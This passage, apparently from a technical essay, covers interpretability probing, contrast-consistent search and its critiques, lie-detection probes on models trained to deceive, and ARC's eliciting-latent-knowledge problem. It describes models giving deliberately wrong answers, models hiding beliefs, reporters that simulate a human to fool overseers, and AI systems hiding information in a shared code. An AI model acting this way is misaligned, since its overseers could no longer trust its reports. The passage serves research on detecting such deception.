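A fixed preference for sums or differences cancels out of I. The test is positive if D₊ and D₋ are both above zero, I is reliably above zero, and I is at least 0.30 times N, the average share of the combination that each problem needs. The 0.30 threshold comes from 420 simulated sets of activations that contained only copies and mixtures, where I/N never exceeded 0.19.

An earlier version of the swap compared probe accuracies and failed where it should have succeeded. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote a sum, probes could read even random functions of the two inputs almost perfectly, so the right operation could not score much higher. The version based on shares then passed on new problems in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, though it gave one false positive in one later set of 270 simulations without a computed value.

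The third test asks whether the model uses the value. Shalev Merin calls it a clamp, and it is a form of activation patching that replaces only part of an activation. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1 that carry the value, and let h and h′ be the activations in two problems. The clamp changes h to

h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

and leaves everything outside those directions alone. If the model uses the value there, its output should change to what the other problem's value implies. Replacing the whole activation shows whether that place matters at all, and replacing random directions shows what an arbitrary change would do. A value counts as used if the clamp succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than the random change, with the interval above zero.

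The directions for a sum overlap with those for its ingredients, so Shalev Merin first removes the overlap with the copied inputs. In one experiment, the clamp changed a written sub-answer in 30% of pairs without this correction and in 2% with it. Without the correction, the copied digit could have been mistaken for an early sub-answer. The corrected clamp does work where the answer is known. Applied one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote a sub-answer, it made the model write the other problem's sub-answer in 61% of pairs, while random directions never did.

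Results from Ouro-1.4B show how far these tests can go with a value the model doesn't write down. In one set of problems, Maya starts with a stickers, a friend gives her b more or takes b away, and she then uses c of them. The model writes only the final number. Just before the last digit of that number, the sum a + b accounted for 0.6% of the remaining variation on addition problems, and the difference a − b for 0.4%. On subtraction problems, the sum accounted for 0.1% and the difference for 0.8%. So I is about 0.45% and N is 0.7%. Their ratio, calculated before rounding, is 0.63, well above the threshold.

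Even so, the model may not compute a + b first. The final answer is a + b − c, and adding c back gives a + b, so an activation containing the final answer and a copy of c could produce the same result. It is also unclear whether the model uses the value there. An early version of the clamp, which did not correct for copies, changed the written digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions.

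### A country that the model never writes

Two-step recall is a clearer case. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B three worked examples and then prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model must identify the city's country and then that country's capital, but it never writes the country. The test covered 1,038 cities in 25 countries that the model could place correctly.

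Replacing the country's directions at the last token of the city's name with those from a city in another country made the model answer with the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing the whole activation did so in 85%, and replacing random directions had no effect. Directions copied from the tokens of the name also had no effect, so the clamp was not simply swapping one city's name for another's.

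A simple readout also identified the country at the last token of the prompt, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the country's directions there in the middle layers never changed the answer, and neither did replacing the whole activation. The model apparently uses the information at the city's token instead. A researcher with only a probe would probably have chosen the last token as the place where the model holds the country, since the answer comes next.

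In these prompts, the request comes before the city's name, so the activations at the name can depend on the request. The experiment therefore shows where the model uses the country when asked for a capital, but not that those activations would have represented the country without the request.

### Are sub-answers ready before the written reasoning?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied when models work out the steps of an arithmetic problem. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A typical problem is

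> A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2; A = ?

The sub-answer is B = 5 and the answer is A = 6. In the main format, the model restates the equations and writes each result as it goes.

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer, and counted a value as computed once a probe's accuracy exceeded 90%. On problems like this one, the best probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations before the chain were 50.5% accurate for B and 17.9% for A. During the chain, they were at least 97% accurate for both. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Patching activations in the chain often changed the final answer, while patching those in the problem had little effect. Kudo and colleagues concluded that the models compute the sub-answers while writing, so the written reasoning reflects how they reach the answer.

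Probe accuracy below the 90% threshold does not show that a value is absent. In Shalev Merin's repetition with Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of probe read one of the original digits in B's equation with only 0.59 accuracy at the last token of the prompt, although the minimal-pair test read it perfectly. The threshold would have wrongly classified that digit as absent.

The patching results are better evidence, but what they show depends on how the model writes its chain. In the format of Kudo and colleagues, the chain repeats "B = 3 + 2" before giving the result, so the model can compute B from the repeated equation whether or not it did so earlier. In a small check with 40 pairs, replacing whole activations before the chain never changed the B that the model wrote, which is consistent with this.

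When the chain did not repeat the equation, replacing the activation at the end of B's equation changed the value written for B in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit worked just as well, so the model seems to take an ingredient from that position rather than a finished sub-answer.

Shalev Merin's own tests leave open whether B exists before the chain. Both places the tests examined contain some combination of the digits beyond the copy ceiling, but the operation swap is inconclusive because the difference is more prominent than the sum even in addition problems. The same pattern appears three tokens before the model writes a value that it is certainly about to produce, so the pattern is not evidence that B is absent.

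The model can also answer directly, without any chain. Kudo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was right 77.8% of the time in this format, and Shalev Merin measured 69%. Since the model must then get from the equations to the answer without writing B, the question is whether it carries B forward from B's equation.

To test this, Shalev Merin replaced the activations in all layers at the five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer with those from another problem. Some pairs of problems had the same answer but different values of B. For example, "A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1" also gives 6, with B = 4. If the model carried forward only B, inserting these activations into the first problem should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is neither problem's answer. Other pairs added the same number to B but had different answers, so carrying forward either B or the final answer would produce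 the other problem's answer.

| Pairs of problems | Predicted answer after replacing the five tokens | Predicted answer after replacing the digit that differs in B's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, different B | 0.2–0.3% | 88–90% |
| Different answers, same number added to B | about 8% | nearly 100% |

The first row is strong evidence that the model does not carry B by itself past its equation. It does not rule out that the model carries a finished answer, because the answers were equal. The 8% in the second row is above zero but below the 10% that Shalev Merin had required, so a weak early answer remains possible. A later analysis traced most of the effect to the "=" directly before the answer. If that sign counts as part of the output, the result fits the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues.

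In these direct answers, the model uses the digits in B's equation until around layer 23 of 28 and forms the answer late. Yet a probe could read B with an accuracy of up to 0.58 at the last token of the prompt, where replacing the whole activation had almost no effect on the answer. These results come from one of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues studied, on single-digit problems that it answered correctly. They might differ for a larger model or harder problems.

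### Present, readable, computed and used

These results support different statements about what a model has done.

| Statement | Evidence needed | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is present | Changing only that value changes the activations in a way that a probe recognises on new questions | The copied digit at the end of the prompt | Whether a probe could read it from a single prompt |
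| The value is readable | A probe from a stated family identifies it in new prompts | The country at the last token | Whether the probe combined the ingredients itself, and whether the model uses the value |
| The model has computed the value | The probe beats the copy ceiling, and the value follows the operation | The sub-answer just before Qwen2.5-7B writes it | Whether the model uses it, or derived it from a later result |
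| The model uses the value | Replacing it, without the copied inputs, changes the output as predicted | The country at the city's token | Whether other tokens also carry it |

The statements can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. The model uses the digits in B's equation without having computed them, and in small transformers that Shalev Merin trained from scratch, a computed value remained readable at tokens where nothing used it.

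Showing that the model has not computed a value requires different evidence, because the probe and the clamp can both miss a value that is there. Replacing whole activations would not miss it, provided the replacement covers every place where the model could have carried the value. In the box texts, a researcher could put a neutral sentence between the last operation and the query, then replace all of that sentence's activations with those from a text where Box 1 holds something else. If the answer changed accordingly, the model would have carried some record of the contents past the operations. If the answer stayed the same, but changed when the researcher replaced the activations in the operations instead, the model would be going back to the separate sentences once the query arrived.

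## What contrast-consistent probing measures

The probes described so far all needed labels, so someone had to know which box held the apple before a probe could learn to find it. No such labels exist for questions that people cannot answer, and those questions matter most for eliciting latent knowledge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. CCS looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its denial have opposite values, on the assumption that few features other than truth behave this way.

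### How the method works

CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions and a trained model whose weights stay fixed.

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer attached. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. Together they form a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average x⁺ activation from every x⁺ activation, and the average x⁻ activation from every x⁻ activation. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".
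4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability, p⁺ or p⁻, that the text is true. Choose its weights to minimise the average over all pairs of

   (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

5. For a new question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities do not add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1² = 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. If both are 0.9, the probe assigns high probability to both a statement and its negation, and the loss is 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45.

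Swapping the first pair of values, so that p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9, also gives a loss of 0.01. The loss therefore separates answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the groups as true and false and kept the better one, though they also describe a way to choose without labelled data.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews, classifying topics and completing stories. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Picking the answer the model rated more probable, after adjusting the probabilities so that each answer won half the time, averaged 67.2%. These averages exclude T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. The gain varied by model. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5% on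 T5 but fell by about two points on RoBERTa. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of what a linear probe could find.

The most suggestive result came from prompts that opened with several wrongly answered questions. These prompts reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But Burns and colleagues found that the model behaved similarly when the opening answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than imitation of the errors.

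### A state that the query produces

CCS reads the model's activations after the model has processed both a question and a candidate answer. Together, these form a statement to judge, which is itself a query.

Causal masking makes the consequence exact for GPT-J, the only decoder-only model of the six. The two texts in a pair are identical up to the answer, so their activations are identical up to there as well. Suppose someone ran CCS on the activations at the question mark. Every probe would then give p⁺ = p⁻ = k, and the loss on each pair would be

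(2k − 1)² + k².

In a left-to-right language model, activations before the candidate answer are the same for both versions of a question, so a probe on them must give both the same probability, k. The contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss is then (2k − 1)² + k², which has a minimum of 0.2 at k = 0.4 whatever the question. The probe would learn nothing about the answer, so CCS can only read what such a model computes from the candidate answer onwards.

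That computation may still use results the model computed earlier. For example, the box text might be followed by "Is the watch in Box 1? Yes". If the model had already computed the answer at the question mark, it would only need to compare that answer with "Yes". Otherwise, it could check the candidate answer against the separate sentences about Box 1. CCS could succeed in both cases, so its success doesn't show that the model represented the answer before it read the candidate answer.

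CCS requires a model that can evaluate the truth of the input and that "actively evaluates" it, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when these conditions hold. A question with an answer attached can prompt the model to evaluate that answer, but the same model may make no such evaluation while it writes a report on a related subject and nobody asks. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which extends CCS with measures of how robust the extracted knowledge is, interprets the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether the proposition in the input is true. That description is fair if readers keep in mind that the experimenter supplied the proposition.

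The candidate answer can also make the task easier. A model that could check a number's factors but not find them would count as knowing them under CCS, as it would under the definition of algorithmic knowledge.

CCS already poses a question, so it is natural to compare it with asking the model and reading its reply. Asking can work surprisingly well, even for models trained to lie. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that asking models whether their own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's best technique used a model fine-tuned for honesty as the classifier and reached 0.88.

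### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attack the assumption that few features other than truth satisfy the CCS loss. Take any rule h that sorts questions into two groups, labelled 0 and 1, for instance by whether the question contains the letter z. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

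(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0,

and the second is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers every question according to the letter z.

A second theorem shows that, with a small correction to the loss, any probe can be changed to answer according to any rule g without changing its total loss. The new probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe's answer differs from g. This only changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so the first term of the loss stays the same. The original second term rewards values near 0 but not values near 1, so the theorem uses min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)² instead, which also stays the same.

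These proofs allow probes of any form, so they do not show that a linear probe could express the letter-z rule or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting features to real prompts and looked at what CCS learned, mainly using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many CCS probes then predicted the added word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews averaged no better than chance. The normalisation step helps to explain how a linear probe can do this. Let d_B be the average difference between the x⁺ and x⁻ activations in the Banana texts, and d_S the same for the Shed texts. Half the texts are of each kind, so normalising subtracts (d_B + d_S)/2 from every difference. What remains is

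(d_B − d_S)/2 for Banana and −(d_B − d_S)/2 for Shed.

These are equal and opposite. If the two words change how the model represents the attached label, normalising leaves a direction along which p⁺ is high and p⁻ is low for one word, and the reverse for the other. This pattern gives a low CCS loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses this by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, which would subtract d_B from the Banana pairs and d_S from the Shed pairs.

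Opinions are common in real datasets, unlike a stray "Banana" at the end. When the prompt included the view of a character called Alice, whom everybody supposedly copied, the probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, worked examples showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and the final example did not state her view. Almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted her wrong answer for companies while still classifying other topics well.

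Farquhar and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind will continue to fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. They also offer a more mundane explanation for the version in which Alice states her opinion: the probe may detect only whether the word attached to the prompt matches the word she used. Under either explanation, the correct answer could still be recovered from the model, since logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. The prompt apparently led the model to compare the attached answer with both the review and Alice's opinion, and nothing in the CCS loss identifies which comparison gives the model's own verdict.

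The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, whose probes tracked Alice's stated view only after she had repeated it several times. Another reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that truth-like features may be few enough to list and check one by one. They doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

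### Why CCS often works anyway

If the loss permits almost any feature, something else must explain why CCS so often finds the truth. Burns and colleagues had already noticed that a simpler method did nearly as well. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and uses the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component) as the probe. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, even though it doesn't use the rule that probabilities should add up to 1.

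In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS works well. The full method scored between 87% and 100%. It scored between 81% and 100% with only the second term, which Burns and colleagues had added to exclude the lazy solution, and between 60% and 70% with only the first term, which expresses the logical rule.

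The reason seems to be that the second term pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, and a probe of fixed length does this by pointing along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. In contrast pairs, truth is often such a direction. Schouten and Bloem replace both terms with a ratio. The sum x⁺ + x⁻ contains what the two texts share, so they look for a direction along which this sum varies little compared with the activations themselves. This problem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights, and accuracy is similar to that of CCS. The solution also shows how many contrasting features a dataset contains. On datasets where CCS was unreliable, the pairs had not isolated exactly one such feature.

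That supports the view of Farquhar and colleagues that CCS finds whatever is most prominent. The problem persists in newer models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several alternatives on Llama 3.1 models, using comments from a fact-checking website. Most methods found political leaning, whether the prompt asked about that or about factual correctness. The researchers also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no right answer, where a good method should be confident only about the mathematics. No method, including those that learn from easy labelled questions, performed reliably across the paper's tests. Combining several probes helped only partly.

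Other successors change the task more. Canavan and colleagues describe internal coherence maximization, which labels a set of statements so that the labels are logically consistent and the model can predict each label from the others. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) train a probe with more than two classes. Both methods still examine what a model does with statements it is given.

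### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether truth probes still work after small changes in wording. They examined CCS and a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had trained with labels. In their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they report that both methods failed "in very basic ways" on LLaMA-30B. In particular, the labelled probes did not generalize from plain statements to negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France".

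Negation is a demanding test because the truth of "Paris is not in France" depends on both whether Paris is in France and the word "not", and changing either one flips the truth value. This is an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute from separate representations of the fact and the negation. A probe that had only learned to detect whether Paris and France belong together would get negated statements backwards. If a linear probe trained only on plain statements succeeds on negated ones, that is good evidence that the model itself has combined the fact with the negation.

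Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure lay in the models rather than the probes. They trained four types of probe on labelled plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones as a control, AUROC on plain statements fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes could not have produced the distinction on their own.

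This is a good reply for capable models, although Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and did not test CCS. Their results on statements joined by "and" or "or" are weaker evidence of computation. If the activations contained only the sum of the two halves' truth values, a linear probe could rank such statements perfectly even though the model had not computed whether the whole statement was true.

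Better probes also do not refute Levinstein and Herrmann's other argument, that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a feature represents truth. The probes are further limited when a model computes answers on demand, because they read the end of a complete statement. Even perfect performance on negations shows only that the model has evaluated the statement by then.

### Models trained to give wrong answers for Bob

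A harder test is whether a probe finds the right answer when the model outputs a wrong one. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". On addition, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" rejects 34 + 25 = 59 and accepts 34 + 25 = 69, in which the first digit of the sum is one too high.

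The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Alice's answers are both correct and what the model outputs, so a probe could have learned either, and only Bob's prompts tell the two apart. They measured the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling comes from probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor comes from probes trained on Bob's labels in his own prompts. Both sets of probes use the final layer.

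The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered an average of 89% of the gap between the floor AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.89, reaching about 0.85. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions for Alice and tested it on hard ones for Bob, it recovered 75%. Probes in middle layers worked best, and those in later layers sometimes matched Bob's wrong answers instead of the correct ones.

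CCS recovered 66% in the main test. Its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, but they were less accurate to begin with. Training on all the examples, including Bob's hard ones, reduced its recovery on Bob's hard questions from 54% to 15%, even though its supposed advantage is that it can train on questions nobody can label.

Two later papers suggest caution about extending these results. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hide beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the eight existing probes it tested failed to flag the characters' false claims. Probe outputs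 may therefore reflect the role a model is playing in some models but not in others. There is also evidence that truth directions shift over a conversation.

### A stored fact or a second computation

A quirky model that gives Bob's wrong answer on an arithmetic task is unlikely to have the right answer stored in its weights. The numbers in the addition task go up to 9,999, so the model cannot have memorised whether most equations are true and has to work it out during the run. For a task about capital cities, the weights may hold the fact, but the model still has to recall it and compare it with the statement.

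Bob's rule for addition also makes the correct sum useful to the model, since it needs 59 to recognise 69 as the answer Bob accepts. This fits what Mallen and colleagues call the "Chameleon" hypothesis, that a model represents the truth in every context and then adjusts its output to suit the character.

By contrast, when the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", so the model could produce it without comparing the sentences. The best method still recovered 98% of the gap. On film and product reviews, where Bob only looks for positive words, it recovered 92%. In these tasks, the model seems to compute the correct judgement separately, alongside the computation that produces its output. The same weights must also produce Alice's answers, and training did not penalise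 the model for still working out her answer when the prompt named Bob.

It is less clear whether the model uses this second result. Mallen and colleagues reflected activations across the plane at right angles to a probe's direction, which reverses the probe's classification. In the middle layers, where the probes tracked the truth best, this had relatively little effect on the model's output. The model may not use the correct judgement when it answers for Bob. But the researchers also suggest that the reflection may push later layers into states that don't normally occur, obscuring any effect.

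Mallen and colleagues call the knowledge they found "context-independent" because it does not depend on the name in the prompt. It could still depend on the query. Some probes recovered 81% of the gap by reading the prompt before any answer was attached, but even these read it after a statement to judge or a question about it. Fine-tuning had also taught the models that every such prompt ends with a request for a verdict.

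### Probing before and after the question

The addition prompts put the name last, as in "34 + 25 = 69. Bob:", so causal masking makes the activations at "69" the same for Alice and Bob. Mallen and colleagues probed the end of the prompt and the attached answer. A simple next experiment would be to train a probe on the activations at "69", using labels for whether the equation is correct. If the probe could predict those labels, the model would have judged the equation before it processed the name.

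The model might still judge the equation only because it has learned to expect a question. To test this, one could begin the prompt with an instruction either to check the next line or to copy it. If a probe could read the verdict at "69" in both cases, the model would be judging equations whether or not it was asked to. If the probe could read it only after the instruction to check, the query would be triggering the judgement.

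A second experiment could use a text that names Bob, describes several boxes, continues with a neutral sentence and only then asks about one box. A researcher could train a separate probe for each possible question at the neutral sentence and compare these probes with one placed after the question. CCS cannot be used at the neutral sentence because no contrast pair exists yet, so the probes there would need labels. They would also need controls, such as minimal pairs and a copy ceiling, to make sure that the probes were not assembling the answer themselves.

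The last column of the table adds activation patching, with a correct answer taken from another text.

| Possibility | Probe before the question | Probe after the question | Replacing the correct answer after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works out the correct answer in advance | Succeeds | Succeeds | Changes Bob's answer only if his error depends on it |
| The question triggers the correct answer and, separately, Bob's error | No better than the copy ceiling | Succeeds | Leaves Bob's answer unchanged |
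| The question triggers the correct answer, and the model derives Bob's error from it | No better than the copy ceiling | Succeeds | Changes Bob's answer to match |

A probe can miss an answer that is present, so its failure to find one before the question would not prove that the answer is absent. The researcher would also have to replace the activations of the whole neutral sentence, as in the test proposed for the box texts, and check whether this changed the correct answer after the question or Bob's reply.

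## Reporters that answer questions from another model's activations

In the experiments on Bob, the model under study read the statement or question before anyone probed it. In ARC's setting, the question is not part of the predictor's input. A reporter receives the question, together with the predictor's activations, only after the predictor has finished its forecast. The reporter must therefore do any work specific to the question, and it may be translating a conclusion the predictor reached or computing its own answer.

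### Two reporters with the same training score

In Christiano and colleagues' model, the people who label the training data also use a Bayes net. A labeller sees the actions and the whole video, infers a probability distribution over the variables in her own net, and uses the relevant variables to answer the question.

A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. Suppose the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator finds the points that contain diamond and reports which of the human's values describes their location. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

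Let z be the state the predictor has inferred, a the actions, and v the video including its forecast part. For a question q, the two reporters compute

direct translator: T_q(z)
human simulator: H_q(v, a).

If people label only situations they fully understand, T and H give the same answers throughout training and have the same loss. If people sometimes mislabel situations, H has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes. T and H give different answers when the vault carries out a plan that fools the viewer.

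Better-informed labellers only postpone this problem. A labeller who tampers with the camera herself can correctly label footage that would fool other viewers, but a reporter could match her labels by simulating a very careful human. AI assistants could teach labellers more, but the reporter could then simulate the better-taught labellers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that training a model on video can discover facts about the world more efficiently than any process that explains them to people, in which case some plans would still fool the best-informed human.

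### A door the predictor never considered

In ARC's test case, the predictor infers a distribution over all its variables, so T_q always has something to translate. A predictor that only has to forecast video doesn't need to infer that full distribution.

Suppose a visitor enters the building by the north door or the south door. Both are off camera and lead to the same lobby, from which the visitor walks into view. The lock on the north door dims the lights slightly while it is engaged, so the predictor keeps track of the lock, L, to get the brightness right. It also keeps track of the arrival time, t, to forecast when the visitor appears. Let D be the door. Then

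P(v | L, t) = Σ_D P(v | L, t, D) · P(D | L, t).

The video looks the same whichever door the visitor used, so P(v | L, t, D) has the same value for both doors and can be factored out of the sum. The remaining terms are the probabilities of the two doors, which add up to 1. The forecast is therefore the same whether or not the predictor works out D, and if working out D takes any capacity, training favours a predictor that doesn't do it.

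One evening the north door is locked when the visitor arrives, so the visitor must have used the south door. The predictor's state contains the lock and the time, but nothing has combined them. If someone now asks which door the visitor used, a reporter could respond in several ways:

- It could decline, and say that the predictor has not settled the matter.
- It could infer the answer from the lock and the arrival time, and say "south".
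- It could simulate a human viewer, who has not noticed the dimmer lights and knows that most visitors use the north door, and say "north".

The simulated answer elicits nothing from the predictor beyond its video. Declining to answer describes the predictor's state correctly, but it elicits no knowledge of the door because the predictor has no finished answer. The inferring reporter elicits two things the predictor had worked out, the lock and the time, but it draws the conclusion about the door itself. Someone guarding a diamond would rather hear "south" than nothing, but the reason to trust the predictor is that it forecasts video well, and its forecasts are no evidence that the reporter reasons well about doors. This remains true even if one treats the predictor and the reporter as a single system that knows the answer, as an access table would allow.

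Ordinary training also would not teach a reporter to decline to answer. The labellers cannot see which variables the predictor worked out, so whenever they know which door the visitor used, they mark "south" or "north" as correct and "not settled" as wrong.

ARC's criteria for clear cases of knowledge exclude the visitor's choice of door because it doesn't affect the loss. This exclusion narrows the problem, but the loss measures video quality, which is a poor guide to what people need to know. If the south door opens only with a guard's key, an owner who knows the visitor chose that door can infer that a guard may have helped.

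A fact can also affect the loss on only some inputs. On snowy days, a visitor who uses the south door might leave wet footprints in view of the camera, so the predictor has to compute which door the visitor used. It can skip this computation on dry days. If a reporter learned from snowy days to read the predictor's variable for the door, that variable would have no value on a dry day, and the reporter would not have been trained to handle this.

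A model may have no separate variable for a fact, even if that fact always matters. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from principles about memes and sociology, without considering what individual people believe or want. It should still be good at forecasting what individuals say. An honest reporter would have to derive those people's beliefs from an unfamiliar theory, and Christiano and colleagues see a risk that training would produce the human simulator instead.

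### Penalising computing time

Since the loss cannot separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues considered adding a penalty for the time a reporter takes, so that training minimises

question-answering loss + λ × computing time,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A human simulator has to run inference over much of the human's net to answer a single question, while a direct translator might simply look the answer up. But looking things up becomes expensive in a large predictor. With 10¹³ variables, almost any question could require reading a great many of them. The hope is that the translator can reuse inference that the predictor had to do anyway, and that this saving grows with the predictor.

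When the predictor has skipped the variable in question, there is less to reuse. Let c_T be the cost of reading and translating the relevant parts of the predictor's state, c_D the cost of any inference the predictor left undone, and c_H the cost of simulating a human. The penalty favours a reporter that answers from the predictor's state only if

c_T + c_D < c_H.

If the predictor has already worked out the state of the door, c_D is zero. In the example, c_D is small because only one step is missing. If the predictor had not tracked the lock either, the reporter would have to start from the video and the actions, as a simulated human does, and could lose its advantage completely.

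The proposal has trouble even when the predictor has worked everything out. If exact inference in the human's net were feasible, c_H would be a fixed amount of computation, and translating from a large enough predictor would take more. Christiano and colleagues think exact inference is implausible, since the world contains problems, such as encrypted messages, that nobody can feasibly solve. But the simulator needs to solve only the problems that come up in training, and the translator might also fail on an encrypted message. For the penalty to work, training would therefore have to include questions that are hard for a simulated human but whose answers are easy to read from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset and found this line of research more hopeful than their earlier ones.

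They also considered penalizing the reporter for the predictor's computation up to the last activation the reporter reads. The predictor produces the forecast video last, so a human simulator incurs the full penalty, while a translator can stop once the predictor has computed the relevant fact. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is compromised, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undetermined. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore finishes sooner than an honest one and incurs a smaller penalty.

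### The predictor's state as a random seed

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

One group of proposals starts from two situations with the same footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, while a direct translator gives different ones. Rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state therefore seems sensible.

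A reporter can earn this reward without translating anything. It can simulate a human and use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the possibilities the human would consider. In the door example, a human might give the north door a probability of 0.7. The reporter could scramble z into a number u between 0 and 1, then answer "north" if u < 0.7 and "south" otherwise. Its answers would change with the predictor's state and never contradict the footage, but they would contain no information about the door.

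In experiments on real models, if a researcher changes some activations and the reporter's answer changes, the reporter is reading the activations, but it may be using them only as a random seed for an arbitrary answer. The change is evidence that the reporter is interpreting the activations only if the new answer is the value they imply. If the target has not computed the variable, no such value exists, so an arbitrary answer is especially hard to detect.

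Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. A naive random seed would fail because scrambled answers are hard to use. But the reporter and the second AI could learn a code that hides information in the reporter's choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Many proposals limited the possible answers or required them to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could still encode information by choosing among the possible worlds that fit the footage. It counted this as a further pessimistic assumption, however, and gave such proposals prizes. Facts like the visitor's door suit such a code because the footage does not settle them.

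Some entrants proposed letting the reporter see only a small, fixed part of the predictor for each question. This assumes that the predictor always stores a given fact in the same place. It might instead keep a list of claims in an internal language, where a claim's position could depend on what else the predictor detected and in what order. A predictor that works out some facts only when they affect the footage could easily store facts this way.

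### Honesty in a causal model

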